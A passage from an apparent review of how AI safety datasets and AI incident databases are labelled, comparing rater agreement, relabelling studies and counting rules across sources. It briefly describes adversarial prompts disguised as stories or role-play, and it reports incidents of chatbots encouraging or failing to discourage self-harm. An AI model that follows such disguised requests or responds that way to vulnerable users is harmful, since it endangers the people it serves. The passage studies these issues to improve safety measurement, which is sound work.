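| DAN | 0.527 | 92% |
| Puzzler | 0.475 | 64% |

Part of this variation is an effect of prevalence. The raters were unanimous more often on DAN than on GCG, yet κ was lower on DAN, as can happen when nearly all the items have the same label. On Puzzler, the raters actually disagreed more. Its prompts only hint at what the user wants, so a rater has to guess the request before deciding whether the response fulfils it.

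The average also includes two sets with a reported κ of 1. The published scores imply that the raters called every item safe in one and every item unsafe in the other. Expected agreement is then 100%, which makes κ undefined (zero divided by zero). Without these two sets, the average is 0.72. The annotators still did well overall, but a common policy doesn't guarantee equal consistency across datasets.

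### Relabelling the hard prompts in WildGuardMix

Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel part of one dataset, WildGuardMix. To find prompts whose danger was hard to judge, they trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the dataset's English training prompts. They then selected prompts from the rest that the classifiers rated, on average, 35% to 65% likely to be harmful.

Six university students labelled these prompts without seeing the original labels. For each prompt, they wrote a sentence about what the user wanted and chose a point on a four-point scale from "Completely Safe" to "Completely Harmful". The researchers later reduced the scale to safe or harmful. After they removed unusable annotations, 1,724 remained, covering 1,275 prompts.

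| Original label | New label | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 72.5% |
| Safe | Harmful | 15.2% |
| Harmful | Safe | 12.3% |

More than a quarter of the labels changed, but the share of harmful prompts rose by only about three percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out, as in the CourtGuard check.

The prompts that moved from safe to harmful were mostly adversarial, meaning that the writer had disguised the request, for instance as a story or role-play. This change affected 18.7% of the adversarial prompts and 7.0% of the others. The paper describes these figures as shares of the prompts originally marked safe, but they average to the overall 15.2% only if they are shares of all prompts of each type. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that disguises fool automated labellers more often than they fool people. If so, two datasets with equally harmful prompts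 could have different numbers of prompts labelled harmful because one contains more disguised requests.

The disguise can also hide a harmless request. One prompt casts the chatbot as a sharpshooter in a dystopian future where survival is the only law, then asks for tips on aiming in a video game. The annotator described the intent as getting help with the game and labelled the prompt completely safe.

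#### What the flip rate measures

The 27.5% flip rate is not a good estimate for WildGuardMix as a whole, because Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts about which classifiers trained on the dataset were unsure. Inconsistent labels can make a classifier unsure, so the rate is probably much lower in the rest of the dataset.

Even on these prompts, the original labels may have agreed with the students almost as often as the students agreed with each other. When several students labelled the same prompt, their κ was 0.55. If about half the labels were "harmful", that corresponds to agreement on about 78% of prompts, compared with 72.5% between the students and the original labels. Most of the flips could therefore be due to prompts that are hard to label, with faults specific to the original labels accounting for only a few percentage points.

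Differences in how strict the students were may also have affected the results. Ferrao and colleagues divided the range from 35% to 65% into six bands and gave each student a different one. If one student was stricter than the others, the prompts in that student's band would appear more harmful. Assigning prompts to students at random would have spread the effect across the whole range.

Ferrao and colleagues tested whether the new labels are better by training the same model in the same way on the same prompts, once with the original labels and once with the students'. The average F1 on held-out data was slightly higher with the students' labels, at 0.811 compared with 0.800. But F1 depends on the labels in the held-out data. If the builders of those datasets had the same idea of harm as the students, a model trained on the students' labels would score better even if another definition were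 equally defensible.

### When discrimination becomes sexual content

Safety datasets for image generators are an even clearer example of mismatched categories. In *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) combined eight of them into a collection of 119,561 prompts. The datasets' builders had used terms such as "NSFW" (not safe for work) and "sexual content" interchangeably, so Bavalatti and colleagues had GPT-4o mini relabel every prompt. The new labels were 16 categories from AIR 2024, a scheme based on government regulations and company policies, plus "Benign" and "Harmful – Other".

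The new labels often differed from the old ones. Most prompts originally labelled "Discrimination/Bias" were relabelled "Sexual Content", although AIR also has a category called "Discrimination/Bias". Many prompts about criminal activity were relabelled "Economic Harm". The labels matched more often for sexual content, self-harm and hate.

Bavalatti and colleagues suggest that the original labels were ambiguous, and they found many prompts that fitted several AIR categories. For example, a prompt for a sexualised picture of female office workers could count as sexual content or discrimination. GPT-4o mini could assign only one category, which may differ from the one the dataset's builder chose.

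#### How accurate the new labels were

The model may also have made mistakes, so Bavalatti and colleagues checked 1,316 of its labels by hand. The table shows the estimated share of correct labels in some of the categories.

| New category | Labels checked | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual Content | 491 | 96% | 94–97% |
| Criminal Activities | 30 | 91% | 79–98% |
| Benign | 258 | 89% | 85–92% |
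| Hate/Toxicity | 77 | 75% | 65–84% |
| Discrimination/Bias | 30 | 62% | 45–78% |
| Economic Harm | 30 | 56% | 39–73% |
| Fundamental Rights | 31 | 39% | 24–56% |

As with the operation and strategy failures in BenchTrace, accuracy that depends on the category can distort a comparison between datasets with different mixes.

The 96% accuracy for "Sexual Content" was measured on a sample of 491 prompts, probably dominated by explicit captions from SafeGenExplicit56k, which supplies 47% of all the prompts. The model could have been right about nearly all of those captions and still wrong about many of the prompts moved from "Discrimination/Bias" to "Sexual Content". Checking 100 of the moved prompts would settle whether they belonged there.

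The figures also measure only precision. Bavalatti and colleagues didn't check how many prompts the model missed in each category, so researchers can't correct the counts from these figures alone.

#### Harmless words, harmful pictures

Bavalatti and colleagues classified more than 45% of the prompts in most of the eight datasets as benign, which is surprising for collections made to test safety. The share is high partly because they called a prompt benign if its text didn't openly ask for a harmful image, even if its author had written it to expose a model's hidden biases.

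Some of the original datasets include such prompts on purpose. ART, for example, pairs prompts with unsafe images collected from public websites. A prompt may be in ART because of its image, but GPT-4o mini was given only the text. The two labels can therefore disagree without either being wrong, as with the refused request, except that here the prompt is harmless and the output is harmful.

The comparison between old and new categories excludes prompts that the model relabeled as benign, so it would omit a prompt that tests for stereotypes without mentioning them. The finding that most discrimination prompts were relabeled as sexual content applies only to those that the model still labeled harmful and could place in one of AIR's 16 categories.

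### Are the differences just different policies?

Defenders of the existing datasets can argue that their labels should differ because they have different uses, and a common label would serve at least one use worse. A company that filters prompts before they reach a model needs labels for prompts, because no response exists yet. A company that trains a model to handle dangerous questions well needs something like BeaverTails' rule, because a label based on the question alone would treat a refusal and harmful instructions as equally bad.

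Policies can also differ in what they forbid. Suleymanov and colleagues describe a healthcare company that wants its chatbot to explain general wellness but not give diagnoses. Another company might want no medical answers at all. In AIMS, an annotator marked a request for an insult about a person's hairy back as completely harmful. The MLCommons summary limits its hate category to attacks based on protected traits, so a rater following it could well label the same prompt safe. Developers of a homework helper for children and developers of a writing tool for comedians might reasonably choose different labels for it.

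Suleymanov and colleagues partly accept this argument. They call the labels they changed "label noise" in the main text, but they write in the appendix that a changed label doesn't mean the benchmark was wrong and may reflect a different policy.

The reply is a persuasive defence of the individual datasets, but it doesn't help anyone compare them, because a count that reflects a different policy is as misleading in a comparison as one that reflects careless raters. Policy differences also can't explain all the disagreement. The BeaverTails workers disagreed on about 18% of safety labels, and agreement among the students who labelled WildGuardMix prompts reached a κ of only 0.55, although the members of each group shared the same instructions.

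Researchers could separate the two causes by relabelling a random sample from each dataset twice. In the first round, new raters would follow the dataset's original instructions. In the second, a different group would follow a single policy used for all the datasets. Suppose 10 of 100 labels change in the first round and 25 in the second. Disagreement between raters would account for about 10 of the 25 changes, and the change of policy for most of the other 15.

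If most of the flips occur in the first round, the dataset needs more raters per item or clearer instructions, and adopting a common policy won't help much. If most occur only in the second round, the labels are sound for their original purpose, but researchers who want to compare the dataset with another have to relabel the items or compare only the harms that both policies define the same way.

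## Can one scheme cover incident reports, research papers and issue trackers?

Raters can apply one scheme to incident reports, research papers and issue trackers, but the resulting counts may not be comparable, even if the raters agree perfectly. In a safety dataset, raters can read the prompt or response they are judging. With these three sources, they usually have only someone's account of what went wrong, and each type of source tends to leave out different details.

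### One event, several records

The incident databases AIID and AIM both draw mainly on news articles but turn them into records differently. The table follows Mengesha and colleagues' description.

| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Source of material | Articles, legal filings and posts that contributors submit | Clusters of articles from a news platform |
| Who sorts it | Human editors | Language models |
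| Later articles about the same event | Editors can add them to the existing record | May become a new record after four days |
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

Suppose a teenager dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, the family sues a month later, and the company settles the following year. AIID's editors would normally attach all the coverage to one record, while AIM might create three. If there are two such deaths, and eight wrongful arrests that newspapers report only once each, the deaths make up two of AIID's ten records (20%) and six of AIM's 14 (43%). The difference comes from how each database groups coverage into records, so correct labels would not remove it.

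Mengesha and colleagues found a real example when they searched both databases for cases where a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, all matching records | 2 | 12 |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| AIM, all matching records | 8 | 77 |
| AIM, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

Matching records rose sixfold in AIID and almost tenfold in AIM, but individual cases tripled in both. The numbers are small, so the identical increase may be a coincidence. The AIM search also covered only US incidents involving certain kinds of systems. Still, removing duplicates and general articles about the problem reduced AIM's 77 records for 2025 to three cases.

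AIID's records need sorting too. The 12 matches for 2025 include three safety tests and three general accounts, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Counting separate harms instead of records doesn't help, because almost all the harms for 2025 come from two of the general accounts. That count rises from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

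Editors can also combine many harms into one record. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. AIID has one record for the whole scandal. A separate record for each family would be just as defensible, and would make discrimination a far larger share of the database.

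The two databases also define an incident differently. AIID includes "near harm", so it counts self-driving Uber cars running red lights as an incident, while AIM would list such events as hazards. A researcher who downloads only AIM's incidents would therefore leave out near misses like these.

AIAAIC, the third repository mentioned earlier, includes a still wider range of events. Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* that one of its records, smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, isn't an AI incident because no AI application caused it. A researcher who keeps such records will find more environmental harm in AIAAIC than in a database that excludes them, however carefully raters apply the category.

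### Which events reach a database

Even a perfect rule for merging articles would miss events that nobody reported. AIID depends heavily on a small group of 123 named contributors, who supplied 84% of its submissions. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they happen to read, so the database partly reflects their reading habits.

The self-harm study suggests that records of failures can grow much faster than the underlying problem. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots responded badly to talk of suicide or self-harm in about 2.4 million of US users' conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. That rise of about 70% is far below the increase in either database. Conversations on the subject tripled over the same period, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell.

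These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues have only medium confidence in them. The databases also mostly record deaths, injuries and lawsuits, which could have risen faster than bad responses. Still, the estimates illustrate how incident counts can rise while harm per use falls.

### Model cards, research risks and incidents

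Some researchers have nevertheless applied one scheme to very different sources. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared three:

- 2,863 risks that developers described in model cards, the documents that accompany published models
- 967 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects them from research and industry frameworks
- 869 incidents in AIID.

The study used two schemes, one from DeepMind and one from the MIT repository. It found that misinformation and malicious use, two of the MIT scheme's seven broad domains, made up the largest share of incidents but received less attention from developers and researchers.

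Rao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to label the model-card risks. Because its answers varied, they ran it three times on each risk and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. They labelled the incident descriptions the same way.

Taking the majority label from three runs reduces random mistakes. If a model is right 80% of the time on every item and its errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But voting makes consistent mistakes more frequent. For example, a swindler might use a fake video of a politician to sell a worthless investment. The right category is malicious use, but if the model chooses misinformation in 90% of runs, the majority will be wrong 97% of the time. All three runs will often agree on the wrong category, so agreement between runs shows only that the model is consistent.

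Measuring accuracy requires a comparison with human labels. Rao and colleagues made two such comparisons and found that GPT-4o matched the human labels for 84% of 50 model-card risks and 83% of the MIT repository's entries. They also reviewed the whole catalogue and judged fewer than 1% of the labels wrong. The review's much lower error rate should be treated with caution, because a person who sees a plausible label may accept it even if they would have chosen another.

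None of these checks covered the incidents. The 84% accuracy was measured on model-card risks, each of which GPT-4o had reduced to a short phrase. It is weak evidence of accuracy on incident descriptions, which are narratives that may involve several harms.

#### A change of rater between sources

Rao and colleagues kept the human labels that the MIT repository already had under its own scheme, so their comparison used human labels for the researchers' risks and model labels for the incidents. The test on the repository suggests that this could inflate the number of incidents under malicious use and misinformation. GPT-4o put 32 entries under malicious use and 26 under misinformation that people had placed elsewhere.

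Those are the two domains that Rao and colleagues found more prominent among incidents than in research. If GPT-4o has the same tendency with incidents, part of the gap comes from using a different rater for each source. The 58 entries are about 6% of the repository, so the effect may be modest, and mistakes in the other direction would reduce it. Rao and colleagues defend some of GPT-4o's choices because the categories overlap, but even defensible choices can distort a comparison if the rater for only one source makes them. The test had already produced GPT-4o labels for the repository, and using them in the comparison would remove this problem.

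The change of rater doesn't affect the comparison between developers and incidents, but the removal of duplicates does. Of the risk sections in model cards, 96% were exact copies of another card's. Rao and colleagues removed the duplicates, so a warning about bias that developers pasted into thousands of cards may count once. The shares in the catalogue therefore reflect how many distinct risks developers describe in each category, not how often they mention them. That suits a catalogue, but the incident shares include repeated events of the same kind.

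### Research papers and GitHub

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) provides better evidence about agreement. It labels 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, using a scheme with 65 types of failure. Raters also recorded whether the agent or something outside it was responsible, the stage of the work at which the failure arose, and the capability involved, such as reasoning or carrying out an action.

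In a pilot, κ was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Li and colleagues then clarified the definitions and the rules for borderline cases. In the full study, agreement between a human annotator and a language model on the type of failure reached 0.72 for papers and 0.81 for GitHub.

A second person then labelled a sample from each source without seeing the earlier labels. The table shows the agreement (κ) between the two sets of labels.

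| What raters decided | GitHub (150 failures) | Papers (80 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what was responsible | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of the work | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability involved | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Type of failure | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The two people agreed slightly better about failure types on papers than on GitHub, but the comparison with the language model suggested the opposite and would have been misleading on its own. On GitHub, the language model also agreed with the first annotator much more closely than the second person did. This may be because keyword rules and language models had proposed candidate labels during the main coding, whereas the second person worked without them.

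The two columns differ by at most 0.08, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. This is some of the best evidence that raters can use one scheme about equally well on different kinds of source, because Li and colleagues used the same scheme and the same two raters throughout and reported the results for each kind separately. The second rater had practised on other items first, so newcomers with only the written definitions might do worse.

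Similar κ values can reflect different amounts of disagreement. On GitHub, 77% of failures arose while the agent was carrying out its task, compared with 31% in papers, so raters were more likely to agree by chance on the stage of a GitHub failure. If the samples resembled the full collections, the κ values imply that the two raters agreed on the stage of about 88% of GitHub failures and 71% of failures from papers.

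That is not enough disagreement to explain the gap between 77% and 31%. Even if every disagreement concerned the execution stage, and resolving them raised its share in papers and lowered it on GitHub as far as possible, the share would still be higher on GitHub, at about 65% compared with 60% in papers. The two collections almost certainly contain different failures, unless both people made the same mistakes.

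#### Why the collections differ

Li and colleagues describe the gap as a difference in which failures each source makes visible. They don't conclude that agents fail differently in research and in practice. A developer whose program stops with an error message has a reason to open a GitHub issue, while a researcher may be more interested in why the agent chose a bad plan.

The search terms may have widened the gap. To find GitHub failures, Li and colleagues used words such as "timeout", "crash" and "wrong tool", which describe problems during execution. Their search for papers used more general words, such as "fault" and "breakdown". They checked whether the result depended on the phrase used for the system, such as "agentic AI" or "agentic workflow", but didn't vary the words for the symptoms. The execution stage had the largest share under every phrase, though that share ranged from 51%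 to 89%.

Missing information can also lead raters to label a failure as an execution failure. Raters chose the stage where the mistake was introduced if there was evidence of it, and otherwise the stage where it first became visible. For example, an agent might plan to issue a refund with a tool that can only take payments. If a paper prints the plan, raters have evidence of a planning failure. If a GitHub issue includes only the resulting error message, they would choose execution. The same failure could therefore get different labels in different sources, even if both raters followed the rule and agreed with each other on each source.

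The scheme's general categories show that failure reports lacked detail more often on GitHub than in papers. Raters used "Non-Agentic Failure (General)" when something outside the agent was responsible but they couldn't be more specific. This category covers 6.4% of GitHub failures and 0.5% of those from papers. Some of these failures would presumably fit more specific categories if the developers had given more detail.

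#### A test of label mapping

Li and colleagues also ran a rare direct test of label mapping by comparing their scheme with MAST. They tabulated which of their 65 types had a counterpart in MAST, then read 50 random GitHub failures and judged whether MAST could describe each one.

According to the table, 33 of the 50 failures had no counterpart in MAST, while direct reading put the number at 39. The two methods disagreed about 14 failures, but the totals differ by only six because some of the disagreements cancelled out. Comparing only the totals would therefore understate the disagreement by more than half. Some of the 14 may come from mistakes in the direct judgements rather than in the table.

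### How well raters agree about incidents

Few agreement figures exist for incident schemes. The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts several schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify an incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues report that none of these schemes covers the whole database. In 2024, when AIID had more than 750 incidents, 214 had labels from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) scheme.

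CSET's scheme separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. Paeth and colleagues, some of whom worked on the scheme, write that repeatedly revising the definitions, examples and procedure reduced variation between raters but didn't eliminate it. They attribute some of the remaining variation to raters' different cultures and experiences. They give no agreement coefficient, so readers can't tell how much variation was left.

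Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* and measured agreement between two raters on a random 150. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73 for harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. Cohen's κ was 0.58 for whether to flag a plausible worst case when the harm was unconfirmed. Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failure modes as provisional.

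The failure mode can be harder to agree on than the harm. At a school near Baltimore, an AI system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The harm is fairly clear, and Jiao and colleagues labelled it a loss of rights and freedoms. They named the system's unreliability as the main failure, but also noted that nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded, so another rater could reasonably have blamed inadequate oversight.

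Raters disagreed most when distinguishing violations of a setting's norms from rule-breaking, and improper use from malicious use. The first two categories together cover 625 incidents, or 47% of the total. But both belong to the same broad family, failures in how people deploy and govern AI, and the two kinds of misuse belong to another, so confusing the categories within each pair doesn't change either family's total. The finding that deployment failures (59%) outnumber model failures (15%) is therefore safer than any ranking of the individual categories, although cases like the one near Baltimore can be assigned to either family.

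The agreement figures provide little information about differences between databases. AIM supplied 86% of the incidents, so a random sample of 150 would contain about 129 from AIM, 16 from AIAAIC and five from AIID. The raters could have disagreed about all five AIID incidents with little effect on alpha.

#### When harm is the harder judgement

In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) developed a scheme for attacks on AI systems, and three of them used it to label five incidents. They disagreed most about harm. Their average Jaccard index, the measure of overlap introduced earlier, was 0.71. Two raters who each chose ten labels would reach that level if they shared a little over eight.

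Bieringer and colleagues call this good agreement, but the index doesn't correct for chance, and the scheme includes factual questions as well as judgements. Five incidents are also too few to show how raters would handle a whole database. ChatGPT did worse, with an agreement index of about 0.55 with the human raters, so the researchers recommend language models only as an aid.

The two studies may have reached different results on harm because their raters had different experience. Two of Bieringer and colleagues' three raters knew much less about classifying harm than the third, and the researchers concluded that raters needed guidelines. Jiao and colleagues' raters had developed harm categories for children and tried them on a first set of incidents. Harm may be easier to label than cause for raters who share that preparation, but other raters can find it difficult.

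### When nobody knows the cause

Training can't supply facts that are missing from a report. Journalists often learn what happened to a victim without learning why the system failed, and companies may have no reason to tell them. According to Agarwal and Nene, in September 2024 neither AIID nor AIAAIC had a field for an incident's cause or severity. Researchers who want to compare causes have to infer them from the articles.

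The strongest argument against using one failure scheme for every source is that some sources give raters much less evidence than others. A developer with a full trace can check whether an agent ignored a message, but a rater with only a newspaper article has to guess. Raters who make the same guess will have high agreement even if they are wrong. Paeth and colleagues add that some facts can never be recovered, for example when a company didn't keep adequate logs. It can also be impossible to know whether harm would have occurred without the AI system, so even mandatory reporting would leave gaps.

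A scheme that requires an answer can make raters guess more. In Jiao and colleagues' study, 112 reports didn't contain enough information to assign a harm to an individual, so the raters left that field blank. The scheme has no category for an unknown failure mode, however, so the raters assigned one to all 112. Some of those labels may be sound, since a report can describe a broken rule without identifying a victim, but readers can't tell which labels are guesses. Agarwal and Nene propose adding a field for cause, which would make records easier to compare, but that field in their own scheme for incidents in critical digital infrastructure has four causes and no "unknown" option.

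A scheme can record raters' uncertainty. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) scheme, which AIID also hosts, describes what a system was for, how it worked and which technical fault caused the incident. Raters mark each label as "known" or "potential", quote the relevant text and explain their choice. Researchers can then count only the known causes, and editors can change a label from "potential" to "known" if an investigation later confirms the cause.

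This is an improvement because it lets readers separate facts from guesses, but it doesn't make the scheme universal. GMF covers technical failures, so it is little help in classifying a deepfake made with a working image generator. Raters can also disagree about how much evidence makes a cause "known", and Paeth and colleagues report no agreement figures for that judgement. In 2024, only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database, had GMF labels.

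Recording unknowns also shows when a comparison is impossible. Suppose raters look for security flaws in 100 incidents from each of two databases.

| | Security flaw | Other known cause | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database A | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Database B | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Security flaws are the recorded cause of 30% of all incidents in A and 20% in B. Among incidents with a known cause, they account for 33% in A and 40% in B, so B has the higher share. The true share could be from 30% to 40% in A and from 20% to 70% in B, depending on how many of the incidents with unknown causes were due to security flaws.

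To narrow those ranges, researchers would need more information about the unknown incidents, from court filings, official investigations or the companies' own logs. More raters or a better definition wouldn't help. Researchers could start with a random sample from each database, if the evidence still exists.
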